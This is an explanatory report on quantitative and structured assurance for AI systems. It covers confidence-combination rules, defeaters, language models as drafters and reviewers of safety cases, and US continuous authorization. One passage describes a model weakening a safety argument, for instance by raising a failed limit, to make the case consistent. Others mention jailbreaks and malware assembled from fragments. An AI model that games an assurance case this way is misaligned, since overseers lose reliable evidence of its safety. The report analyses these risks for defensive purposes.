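A weighted average is *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, with weights that add up to 1. It is valid only if each sub-claim covers a separate part of the risk and the weights match the sizes of those parts. If 90% of harmful requests are in English and 10% in Portuguese, and the assistant complies with 0.4% and 3% of them respectively, its overall rate is 0.66%. But averaging the test result with the claim that the grader works makes no sense, because a broken grader makes even a good score worthless.

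Other rules combine confidence, a person's estimated probability that a claim is true. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applies seven rules to three sub-claims with confidence *c* of 90%, 85% and 80%, and so doubt *d* (100% minus *c*) of 10%, 15% and 20%.

| Rule | Formula | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃), or 0 if negative | All three are needed, and they may depend on each other in any way | 55% |
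| Product | *c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃ | All three are needed, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Conditional chain | *c*₁ × 0.89 × 0.95 | All three are needed, and each later figure assumes that the earlier claims hold | 76.1% |
| Average | (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃) / 3 | They cover separate, equal parts of the risk | 85% |
| Weighted average | 0.5*c*₁ + 0.3*c*₂ + 0.2*c*₃ | They cover separate, unequal parts of the risk | 86.5% |
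| Highest value | max(*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃) | They remove the same doubts about one claim | 90% |
| Product of doubts | 1 − *d*₁ × *d*₂ × *d*₃ | They remove doubts about one claim independently | 99.7% |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45% depending on the rule, so someone has to justify the choice of rule for each step of the argument.

One example in Bloomfield and Rushby comes from a frontier AI safety case, which claims that the developer takes a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of attack. This requires detecting the attack (48% confidence), revising the safety case (81%), and then taking the system offline (56%). Each figure already assumes that the earlier steps worked, so multiplying them gives the correct confidence in the claim, about 22%. Adding up the doubts instead gives zero confidence, because they total more than 100%.

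The rule for combining independent lines of evidence can lower confidence in a claim even when the added evidence reveals no problems. Bloomfield and Rushby combine 95% confidence from testing with 90% from static analysis (checking program code without running it) and get 99.5%. They then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are different enough, and get about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. A pipeline that used this rule should at least keep the higher of the combined figure and the testing figure.

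### Bayesian networks and belief functions

A Bayesian network can represent more complicated dependencies. Each node is something uncertain, such as whether the grader is accurate, and arrows show what it depends on. The probability of any combination of values is

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = the product of P(*x*ᵢ | the nodes with arrows into *x*ᵢ)

Leaving an arrow out of the network makes a hidden assumption of independence. If one grader judged both the malware test and a jailbreak test, the network needs an arrow from the grader to each result. Without those arrows, it would count the two passes as independent evidence.

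Bloomfield and Rushby model software tests that rely on an oracle, a reference that determines whether each output is correct. Engineers derive both the oracle and the software from one specification, so a mistake there can make both wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby report a 33.07% chance that a faulty system passes, or 13.33% if the engineers first require a specification that is easy to test. The probabilities printed in their report instead give about 13.7% and 7.6%. The published results would follow if the calculation had used 86%, rather than the printed 30%, for the chance that a bad oracle passes a faulty system. Requiring an easily tested specification is still good advice, since it nearly halves the risk even with the printed probabilities, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they made up the inputs. But a reviewer who saw only the results would have little chance of spotting the error.

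Dempster-Shafer theory separates disbelief from ignorance. Each source divides a total of 1 between "true" (*t*), "false" (*f*) and "unknown" (*u*). Dempster's rule combines two sources as follows:

*t* = (*t*₁*t*₂ + *t*₁*u*₂ + *u*₁*t*₂) / (1 − *K*), where *K* = *t*₁*f*₂ + *f*₁*t*₂

*K* measures the conflict between the sources, and dividing by 1 − *K* discards it. The rule therefore assumes that their disagreement carries no information. It also assumes that the sources are independent. Suppose the malware test assigns 0.9 to "safe" and 0.1 to "unknown", while a red team that found a jailbreak assigns 0.6 to "unsafe" and 0.4 to "unknown". The combined belief that the assistant is safe is still 78%. An engineer should investigate the jailbreak instead of relying on the combined result.

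Subjective Logic, a related method, calculates its values from *r* successes and *s* failures:

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic to update confidence in a traffic-cone detector as a simulated car drives. Periods without violations raise confidence, and a violation cuts it immediately, a deliberate departure from Bayesian updating. Before the drive, the detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, which gives a belief of 0.956. The researchers then add some uncertainty for the quality of the test data. The 0.956 estimates how often the detector succeeds, not the probability that a claim about the detector is true. If the coding assistant complied with 31 of 2,000 harmful requests, the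 same formula would give a belief of 0.98, even though the result contradicts the claim that it complies with fewer than 1%.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns a Subjective Logic operation to each kind of link in a GSN argument, with different operations for independent and dependent evidence. For every link, somebody still has to estimate how likely the conclusion is if the premise is true, and how likely it is if the premise is false.

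### The Composable Assurance Framework

Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, builds combination rules into the pipeline. The Composable Assurance Framework stores each result as a Formal Safety Assertion, which has six parts:

- a property identifier, such as robustness to a type of attack
- a description for human readers
- the metric
- the value
- the evidence, including a fingerprint of the tested file and a link to the logs
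- the context, such as the dataset and software version.

This resembles the evidence record described earlier, but the standard property names let a program apply three kinds of rule to the values.

- **Propagation** works out an assertion about a changed item from assertions about its earlier form. The property itself may change. A dataset can simply be free of personal information, but a model trained on data may leak what it memorised, so it gets a score for resisting attempts to extract that data.
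- **Aggregation** combines assertions about components that work in parallel.
- **Dependency** makes one assertion valid only if others are. A chatbot counts as "truthful" only if the pipeline has verified the accuracy of its data and the quality of its document search. If the team changes this definition, it doesn't have to edit every release policy that uses it.

Zhao demonstrates the rules on a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. The example is a proof of concept, and the paper reports no measurements from a working product. The example's arithmetic is still worth checking, because a real pipeline could make the same mistakes.

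The chatbot starts with 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate. The developer adds 2,000 from a less reliable source, at 80%. The propagation rule takes an average weighted by the number of documents:

(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92

The 0.92 figure is correct for a document picked at random, but users' queries aren't random. If half of them lead to the new documents, the figure is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.875. That could easily happen, since developers often add documents on topics that users are asking about. No one has tested the merged collection either, and its old and new documents may contradict each other. The pipeline should label 0.92 as an estimate and require a measurement before release.

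The next rule is more convincing. After training the document-search model, the pipeline checks that the model's error on held-out data stayed below a set limit for the last ten rounds of training. Unless this check passes, a dependency rule invalidates later performance results, so a good score doesn't count if the training run was broken.

Zhao illustrates aggregation with two models that vote, with robustness of 0.8 and 0.6, and takes the minimum, 0.6, as a conservative value. It is conservative if one correct model is enough, because the system would then resist at least 80 of 100 attacks. But if the system is safe only when both models respond correctly, 0.6 is the most optimistic value. Both models resist the same 60 attacks at best, about 48 if their failures are independent, and only 40 if they fail on different attacks.

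After release, a monitor checks a sample of 1,000 answers and finds that the factual error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy is to alert engineers at 3% and restore the previous version above 4%. For 50 errors in 1,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.8% to 6.5%. The alert is justified because the whole interval lies above 3%, but the data don't establish that the true rate has passed 4%. A developer might reasonably roll back anyway as a precaution, but that might not help here. The likely cause of the rise is that users have moved to topics the documents cover poorly, and the previous version was probably no better on those topics.

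### Numerical confidence and its critics

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a review for NASA, examined 12 techniques. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an example unsuitable for building variations.

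In one counterexample, Graydon and Holloway took a safety argument covering 21 hazards and replaced the evidence that engineers had eliminated one hazard with strong evidence that they had not. The score for overall safety fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, because the good results for the other hazards masked the bad one. They then counted 19 of the hazards as one, without changing the system or what was known about it, and the score dropped to 0.079. With a different technique, lowering confidence in the hazard list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

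Graydon and Holloway objected more broadly that hardly anyone had tested whether the numbers were trustworthy. Most proposals offered a single example with a plausible answer. One was tested in an experiment with 31 master's students, but its designers used the same results to set the technique's parameters and to judge its accuracy. In a survey about another, 13 of 21 safety experts expected it to make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway also found no reliable source for the inputs, such as how strongly a given kind of test supports a given kind of claim. They suggested checking whether different assessors reach similar figures and whether low confidence predicts accidents.

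Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should estimate confidence only after they have established that the argument is logically sound and dealt with specific doubts, as in their method, Assurance 2.0. Strong evidence of an uncontrolled hazard would stop the review before anyone calculated a score. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply the score by confidence in the hazard list, so doubt about the list lowers the final score proportionally.

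This reply deals with the extreme examples only by relying on reviewers to catch them. A moderately weak sub-claim can still go unnoticed in an average. For example, nineteen sub-claims at 95% and one at 60% average 93%. The reply also doesn't address the lack of testing.

Both words and numbers can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted "fair chance" differently, and the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on figures that understated the risk. Numbers are most useful for working out the consequences of being wrong. Suppose the coding assistant's developer is 95% confident that the compliance rate is at most 1%, but thinks it could be 15% if that is wrong. The expected rate could then be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 15% = 1.7%, which is above the limit despite the developer's high confidence.

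### Recording doubts and resolving them

A developer can instead record each defeater and resolve it separately. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. A jailbreak that works on 5% of requests rebuts the claim that the coding assistant complies with fewer than 1%. A faulty grader only undercuts that claim, since the true rate may still be below 1%.

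Eliminative argumentation builds a safety case around the reasons a claim might be wrong. Engineers list these doubts, and confidence in the claim grows as they eliminate them. Eliminating seven of ten doubts doesn't make the claim 70% likely to be true, since the other three may be the serious ones.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) combines a search for defeaters with arguments that are as deductive as possible. In a deductive argument, the sub-claims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, arguing the opposite case helps reduce confirmation bias. The developer must defeat every doubt, for example with new evidence or a change to the system, or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. Small doubts can add up. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, ten unresolved warnings from an automated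 code check might be acceptable, but not 100.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this method to the claim that monitoring detects all new cyber attacks within a day. For illustration, it assumes that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns only the speed of detection. It also notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to propose their own confidence thresholds based on the system and its deployment risks.

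Poor records make doubts hard to revisit. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including who raised it, why it matters, what risk remains and what should reopen it. They tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet tested them with users. A shortened card for the coding assistant might look like this.

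```
id: D7
challenges: G3
type: undercutting
doubt: The test set has no requests split across several files.
raised_by: red team, 2026-09-21
severity: significant
status: open
proposed_fix: Add 400 split requests and rerun the test.
reopen_if: The assistant gains a new way to read files.
```

A pipeline can block releases while a significant defeater is open, and can reopen defeater D7 when the list of tools changes, but people have to judge whether 400 new requests are enough to resolve D7. A list of defeaters may be empty only because nobody looked hard, so the safety case should also record who searched for them and how. Developers have begun to use language models to help find defeaters.

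### A signed judgement and a list of doubts

Zhao proposes an Expert-Signed Attestation for questions that no metric can settle, such as whether a system respects human values. The release policy requires this digitally signed review alongside the automated results. In one example, a release needs both a harmlessness score above 0.98 and an approved ethical review.

In slides from 2024, the security company NCC Group suggests wording for such a statement, in which the evaluator writes "I judge" the system to be, for example, adequately safe or unsafe. It treats calculated confidence as a way to explore trade-offs and leaves the verdict to the evaluator. This makes a named person responsible for the decision, although their judgement may still be wrong.

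For the coding assistant, the signed statement should list the documents the reviewer read, the defeaters still open and the version's fingerprints. The staleness algorithm can then mark the signature as suspect after a change, as it would any other evidence from a person. If every small edit needed a new signature, reviewers might start signing without reading, so the developer could require one only when a change affects the red team's report or another human review, or when someone opens or closes a significant doubt.

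An overall score is useful for comparing versions or deciding where more testing would help most, but it can hide what is wrong. Suppose two versions of the assistant both score 93%, but one has small doubts spread across twenty sub-claims and the other has a new tool that nobody has tested. Engineers could see the difference, and what to do next, from a list of open doubts. A list is harder to read at a glance, and counting its entries would be misleading, since one untested tool may matter more than forty trivial warnings. A status page could show the score for planning, but the release gate should depend on the required tests, the open defeaters and the signature. Otherwise, the developer could raise the second version's score to 94% with a few more easy tests and release it with the new tool still untested.

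## Language models as drafters and reviewers of safety cases

People wrote every claim and doubt in the coding assistant's safety case, and must revise them whenever the assistant changes. Researchers and some companies have started to give parts of this work to language models. The work divides into five tasks.

| Task | Input | What the model does | Output | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an argument | A requirement, a description of the system, company documents | Searches the documents, divides the top claim and cites evidence | New claims and links | An engineer examines each step and opens each cited file |
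| Fill a pattern | The pattern and the documents | Finds a value for each gap | A completed table | An engineer compares each value with its source |
| Find defeaters | A claim, its support and its context | Lists reasons why the claim might fail | Candidate defeaters | An expert accepts or rejects each one and records why |
| Review an argument | The whole argument and a list of criteria | Compares each node with each criterion | Problems and suggested fixes | A reviewer confirms the problems and looks for others |
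| Propose edits after a change | The change, the stale nodes, the new results | Rewrites the affected text | Edits in version control | The owner of each claim approves or rejects its edit |

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that most published systems cover drafting or defeaters. Many used GPT-4-generation models, so their error rates are out of date, but the weaknesses in how researchers measured success still matter.

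### Drafting arguments and filling patterns

Sivakumar (2024) ran an early experiment for a master's thesis, *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*. Sivakumar asked GPT-4 a set of 19 questions about the rules of GSN, then had it write safety cases for systems that already had published ones. The generated cases had moderate accuracy and high semantic similarity when measured against three published cases. Sivakumar warned that GPT-4 could invent content and answer the same prompt differently each time.

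Filling in a pattern is a narrower task, because the model only supplies the details. Yu and colleagues describe work by Odu and colleagues (2025), who gave GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o patterns written as formal rules. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) describes the results as "relatively good", but not good enough to certify critical systems without human involvement. A model is worth using here only when a value for the pattern has to be extracted from prose. If the pipeline already holds a value such as "3 of 500" in an evidence record, an ordinary program can copy it without any risk of inventing a number.

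Newer systems let the model search for evidence itself. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. Its agent starts with one requirement from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and a short product description. It searches the company's documents, reads the results and refines its search until it judges it has enough. Then it writes the argument as structured data. It is instructed to state any gaps and to save nothing until the user confirms. The whole system runs on the company's own computers, which keeps confidential documents away from outside suppliers but limits the choice of model.

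The agent produced 70 assurance cases covering seven requirements for PATROLIoT, a wildfire monitoring system. Of their 356 items of evidence, 307 (86%) referred to a source document. Ikhwantri and colleagues say that this percentage measures traceability rather than correctness. They treat the other 49 items as a sign of gaps in the company's documentation, although the agent may have missed a document or made the evidence up. The references led to 42 sources, only 22 of which had a file extension, so a pipeline should match each reference to a file before it accepts a draft.

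Ikhwantri and colleagues also trained a second model to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. It reached 88% accuracy on records from an independent auditor, but the test had only 24 or 30 pairs of statements, depending on the setting. With 21 correct out of 24, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 97%. The training examples were also easier than those in actual review, because the negative ones paired evidence with an unrelated claim. A reviewer of the coding assistant's safety case has to notice when evidence concerns the right claim but an old version of the assistant.

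### Similarity and soundness

A draft can closely resemble a good safety case and still be wrong. Cosine similarity, a common measure, represents two texts as lists of numbers *a* and *b* and calculates

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The simplest form of cosine similarity compares word counts. The coding assistant's top claim (G1) is "In its released configuration, and with its present users, the assistant complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests." Replacing "fewer" with "more" reverses the claim, but the cosine similarity between the two versions is still 22/23, or 0.96. BLEU, which compares sequences of up to four words, gives about 0.85. "The product now in use refuses over 99% of malware requests" means nearly the same as G1, but its cosine similarity to G1 is only 0.25. Measures based on meaning would rate this paraphrase higher, but they can also give high scores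 to sentences on the same subject that contradict each other.

The human-written reference cases used to test models are also a problem. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in the NASA memorandum *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance cases. Eight studied how well their method worked, and six tested whether a model could reproduce something people had written. The human examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have memorized them. They were also small academic examples that left out much of what real certification demands. Such tests also give a model a low score when it produces a good argument that differs from the human one.

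A more informative test would plant flaws in safety cases that experts have already reviewed carefully. In the coding assistant's safety case, the researchers might reverse a limit, cite a test of an older version, delete the claim that the test set is representative, or attach a traffic review that covers only employees. Reviewers who don't know where the flaws are would work alone, with a model, or with a checklist. The researchers would compare the share of flaws found, the false alarms and the time taken. To test drafting, they could leave an outdated report among the source documents and see whether the model cites it and whether the engineer notices.

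Such a study has to be fairly large. If reviewers alone find 70% of flaws and a model raises this to 80%, the sample-size formula for two separate groups gives

*n* = 6.18 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 230 flaws per group

for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The study also needs many reviewers, because one careless person would miss flaws throughout a case.

Researchers should measure how many flaws reviewers and the model find together, because the model's score alone shows little about what it adds. If reviewers find 70 of 100 flaws and the model finds 60, together they find 88 when the model catches 60% of the 30 flaws that reviewers miss, but only 75 when 55 of the model's 60 are flaws that reviewers also find. The total could be lower still if reviewers search less carefully once they have the model's list.

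### Finding defeaters

Suggesting defeaters looks like a safer job for a model than drafting, because a bad suggestion wastes some of an expert's time but doesn't enter the argument. Gohar and colleagues proposed this in *CoDefeater* (2024), using a GPT model. Graydon and Lehman describe an early experiment in which researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Human assessors compared the answers with known defeaters and found a complete match for more than half. This again tests replication, so a model gets no credit for raising a serious doubt that wasn't already known.

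Viger and colleagues (2024) instead had two safety experts rate the defeaters themselves. A model produced 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, covering a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the collider. The experts gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three parts: what the flaw is, where in the argument it lies, and why it matters. One defeater was that the effectiveness of a "black box" radar and machine-learning system was uncertain. It got 1 point for a vague flaw, 0 for location because it identified no particular claim, and 2 for a clear reason.

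Rohlinger and colleagues found that the two experts gave the same rating on why the cruise-control defeaters mattered in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%, when chance alone would produce 57%. Across both systems and all three parts, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when most ratings are high, as they were here, but 56% agreement is itself poor. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on one expert's opinion alone to judge a suggested defeater.

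Rohlinger and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on defeaters that both experts had rated the same way. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false positives, was 0.84. The classifier could help sort a long list of defeaters, but those on which experts agree are probably easier to classify. Another limitation is that the ratings concern whether a defeater is specific and reasonable, and a defeater can be both and still be unfounded.

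Graydon and Lehman question how much these lists add. Some published defeaters are ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, that the engineers' hazard analysis should already cover. A list that mostly repeats the hazard analysis adds little, and the system may become less safe if engineers cut that analysis short because they have the list.

Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." Their Defeater Cards, described in the previous section, are meant to record enough detail to prevent this, along with the name of any automated tool involved. One example is a drone that detects other aircraft by combining radar, optical and radio data. The safety argument relied on several sensors providing redundancy. But when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining their data amplified their shared errors. The card records what triggers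 the fault, how to fix it, and that the fix isn't available on every airframe.

A completed card still needs checking. The affected claim is C3.2 on the drone card but G1.2 in the accompanying text, so a pipeline that followed the card could mark the wrong claim as in doubt. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer lists minor doubts and leaves out serious ones to make the safety case look robust. With a language model, a developer could generate 200 trivial doubts in a minute, resolve them all and present the total as evidence of rigour.

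### Reviewing a whole argument

Yu and colleagues tested models as reviewers. They gave four published GSN cases to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and asked for reviews against the four criteria in the GSN standard:

- whether a reader can follow the argument
- whether it is well formed
- whether it is complete and unambiguous enough to understand
- whether the premises are convincing.

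The study used three prompts. The first described GSN and the criterion, the second added step-by-step instructions, and the third also included a worked example. Running each combination five times produced 960 reviews. There was no answer key, so one researcher agreed guidelines with a colleague and then rated every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

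Scores were clearly better with the full prompt than with the basic one. DeepSeek-R1's average improved from 2.92 to 1.95 and GPT-4o's from 3.59 to 2.49 (lower is better). Scores for usefulness were worse than for the other measures. Even with the full prompt, DeepSeek-R1's usefulness averaged between 1.9 and 3.0, depending on the criterion.

Many of the errors were on points that an ordinary program can check. The safety case for a drug pump used the identifier G3 for both a supported claim and an unsupported one, and Gemini reported that both were unsupported. All four models missed some undeveloped claims and some duplicate identifiers. A pipeline should therefore run its structural checks first and use the model for questions about meaning. The models also criticised evidence documents they had not been given, and developers can reduce this by supplying the files.

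The models also graded the safety cases, and their grades agreed about as often as expected by chance (kappa between −0.16 and 0.15). A release gate should not depend on grades with so little agreement. Today's models may well do better, but repeating the study could not show how many real flaws they miss, because nobody knows how many flaws the four cases contain.

### Proposing edits after a change

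In continuous assurance, language models would be most useful for repairing the argument after the change impact analysis has marked the affected nodes. For example, when the coding assistant gains web access, the pipeline could send a model the change, those nodes and the current argument. The model might propose a new claim about harmful requests that use the web, mark it as undeveloped, and list the test the claim needs.

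A model may make a safety case consistent by weakening its argument, since that is often the easiest way. After a failed test, for example, it could raise the 1% limit. The developer can guard against this with permissions that let the model update references and add claims or doubts, but allow only a person to change a limit, delete a claim, remove an "undeveloped" mark or close a defeater.

There is little evidence on how well language models keep safety cases up to date. Yu and colleagues describe ATTEST, a 2023 language-processing tool that includes a step for updating assurance cases but relies on pattern matching. Ikhwantri and colleagues measured how well their agent drafts new cases, not whether it can keep an existing case correct through repeated changes.

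### NASA's objections and the replies

Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies they surveyed had not shown that language models work for assurance cases. Four of the studies tested models on notation, but the answers are in manuals on the web, and someone can know what a goal is in the notation without being able to argue that an aircraft is safe. Language models also produce plausible text without regard for whether it is true. For example, when someone searched Google for safety cases for "PES", presumably meaning programmable electronic systems, the AI overview returned advice on protective equipment such as masks, gloves and full body suits.

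Graydon and Lehman's strongest objections concern people, so a better model wouldn't remove them. Supervising a draft is a different task from writing one, and they point out that nobody knows how well engineers do it, even though researchers often reply to objections by saying that an engineer will check the output. They want experiments on the complete system of person and model, and they list 14 open questions, including whether engineers would still notice counterevidence.

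They also doubt that a model that saves typing would save much effort, because the hard part of a safety case is the thinking. If models are useful because they have learned common argument patterns and defeaters, a company could give its engineers those patterns and a checklist instead.

In the slides *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, which draw on work with Rushby, Bloomfield (2025) points out that the people who would otherwise write the cases often do badly too. Bloomfield thinks engineers have to justify using AI for now, but may in future have to justify not using it. Bloomfield also distinguishes people who produce a good case despite struggling from those who produce one because they struggle. If engineers come to understand their system by struggling with the argument, a model that drafts it for them removes part of the benefit, even if the draft is good.

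Other replies narrow the claim. According to Yu and colleagues, Diemert and colleagues (2025) identified four common uses of language models and seven new ones, and gave a method for weighing the risk and benefit of each. Judging each use separately makes sense because a model that writes the whole argument poses much more risk than one that suggests doubts to an expert who has already written down their own. Structured prompts and access to the real documents also address some of the complaints about vague or invented text. None of these replies supplies the experiments on human supervision that Graydon and Lehman asked for.

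### When related models agree

A language model may also have written much of what the safety case describes. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, by Ericsson engineer Britto (2026), discusses this. The code, specification, tests and evaluations may come from the same family of models, rely on the same retrieved documents, or share one mistaken interpretation. Seemingly independent pieces of evidence may then repeat the same error.

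Suppose a coding assistant's definition of a harmful request uses the phrase "working malware". An AI agent might take this to mean a complete program and write an output filter that lets fragments through. If the same model also writes the test requests, the grader's instructions and the safety argument, it may treat fragments as harmless in all of them. Every test would then pass and the reviewing model would find the argument consistent, even though an attacker could assemble the malware from four answers.

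A simple calculation gives a sense of the effect. Let each check miss 20% of faults. If the checks are independent, two of them both miss 4% of faults, and three all miss 0.8%. Now let half of each check's misses come from a misreading that all the checks share, affecting 10% of faults. Each check then misses about 11% of the other faults independently, and the share that two checks both miss is

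0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11² ≈ 11%

A third check reduces this only to about 10%, and more checks from the same source cannot lower it further. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites older work on arguments with several lines of evidence, which explains why diverse evidence may not be independent.

Using a model from another company may help, but different models learn from much of the same text and can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Varying the source of the information is probably more useful. A person could write the definition of harm with examples of fragments, and the test requests could come from real attacks. The developer should also record which model wrote each item, so that if somebody later discovers the misreading, the pipeline can mark everything that model wrote as suspect.

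Britto lists six gaps that stand between present practice and a system that could do most of this reasoning itself.

| Gap | Example from the coding assistant |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a specification is good enough to act on | The definition of harm doesn't mention fragments |
| Choosing what evidence a change needs | A new tool needs a new claim and a new test set |
| Producing that evidence quickly and at the right scale | A sandbox reproduces only the parts that an edit affects |
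| Judging whether evidence is relevant, strong and independent | The tests and the grader share a misreading |
| Knowing which evidence survives a change | Nobody linked the grader's test to the system prompt |
| Deciding what an agent may do on the present evidence | The malware test is stale, but an agent wants to release a new filter |

Techniques exist for parts of each problem, but Britto complains that expert engineers still have to select and connect them. Having models write more tests isn't enough by itself. Britto cites a 2026 study in which adding agent-written tests did little to help fix software problems.

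The paper is a research agenda, and Britto calls its architecture a hypothesis rather than an implemented solution. A convincing demonstration would apply changes with different levels of risk to one system and measure, among other things, how often the system gives false assurance and how much unnecessary human intervention it requires. The last gap is the easiest for a developer to start on. While the malware test is stale, an agent could still prepare a change to the filter, but the pipeline would withdraw the agent's permission to merge or release the change until the test passed again.

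## Automated compliance and continuous authorization in cybersecurity

The US government has traditionally approved a computer system for a fixed period after officials read documents about it. The Defense Department and a federal programme for cloud services now also offer approval that depends on continuing checks. A pipeline that withdraws an agent's permission while its evidence is stale applies the same idea on a smaller scale.

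### Approval on paper

Before a US federal system goes into service, an authorizing official must accept its security risks and sign an authorization to operate (ATO). Under the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a team rates how much damage a breach would cause and selects security controls to match. These are required safeguards, such as disabling unused accounts. Assessors examine the controls, and the official reads documents that include a security plan, a risk assessment and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses. An ATO has typically lasted up to three years, though the software might change every week.

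The framework includes monitoring after a system is authorized, but this was often weak. In the 2022 memo *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*, the Department of Defense's security chief wrote that the department's practice focused on obtaining authorizations and fell short on monitoring risk afterwards. The Department of War (2025), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, announced a replacement for the framework and blamed static checklists and manual processes for leaving systems vulnerable and slowing the delivery of secure software.

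In Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate’s mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026), Rachel Bondi, a Navy technology official, compared the paper process to inspecting whether a building is up to code. She described much of it as "check the box" work that she wants to automate so her staff can concentrate on what she calls cyber firefighting. In *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage* (2026), Kroger, from the consultancy Rise8, blames how officials use the framework rather than the framework itself. Kroger argues that teams which prepared real monitoring plans and assessed controls honestly could move quickly under the old rules. If so, a new framework will help only if people carry it out better than the last one.

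### From a written control to a repair task

Compliance as code turns a written control into a machine-readable requirement, an automated check, a recorded result and, if the check fails, a repair task. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) provides standard file formats for these steps.

Suppose the coding assistant's developer sells it to federal agencies as a cloud service. One control in NIST's catalogue, AC-2(3), requires an organisation to disable accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone, violate policy or have been inactive for too long. The catalogue leaves the time limits blank. The limits and results below are invented.

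| OSCAL document | What it records about the control |
|---|---|
| Catalog | The text, the identifier "ac-2.3" and the blanks for the time limits |
| Profile | The limits for this class of system: disable accounts within 1 day once they have been inactive for 90 days |
| Component definition | How a supplier's sign-in software can meet the control |
| System security plan | How this service meets it: a nightly job disables old accounts, and the identity team is responsible |
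| Assessment plan | The test: list every account and look for enabled ones last used more than 91 days ago |
| Assessment results | 2 of 412 accounts failed |
| Plan of action and milestones | The task: disable both accounts, find out why the nightly job missed them, and finish by Friday |

OSCAL only describes the test, so a separate program runs it and writes a finding. The finding looks roughly like this (real files use longer identifiers and need more fields).

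```
finding:
  title: Inactive accounts still enabled
  target:
    type: statement-id
    target-id: ac-2.3_smt.d
    status:
      state: not-satisfied
  related-observations: [obs-112]
  related-risks: [risk-031]
```

The "target-id" points to the exact clause about inactivity, so software can trace the failure back to the requirement and forward to the risk and the repair task. If an agency shortens the limit from 90 days to 60, the same links show which check has to run again.

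Other clauses are harder to automate because somebody has to decide what counts as a policy violation before a program can look for one. The test also covers only the 412 accounts on the list, so it would miss an old database with its own logins.

### Continuous authorization in the Defense Department

The 2022 memo created a continuous authorization to operate (cATO), which lets a team that meets three conditions keep deploying updates without a new authorization for each period. The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization Implementation Guide* justifies cATO mainly by the need to deliver software faster than the traditional process allows.

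- **Continuous monitoring.** The team monitors every control, automatically and in near real time where feasible, and the results go to a dashboard that the authorizing official can see. Manual checks stay on slower schedules.
- **Active cyber defence.** The team can deploy countermeasures against an attack in real time or close to it. Scanning and patching alone do not qualify.
- **A secure software supply chain.** The team builds its software in a pipeline that follows an approved design for DevSecOps, which combines development, security and operations.

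The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* add entry requirements. The applicant must already hold an ordinary ATO with no findings rated "High" or "Very High". Assessors look at the platform, the processes and the people, so an untrained team should fail even with good tools. The team must still submit much of the old paperwork. It must also have outside specialists try to break in (a penetration test) within 90 days and then every year.

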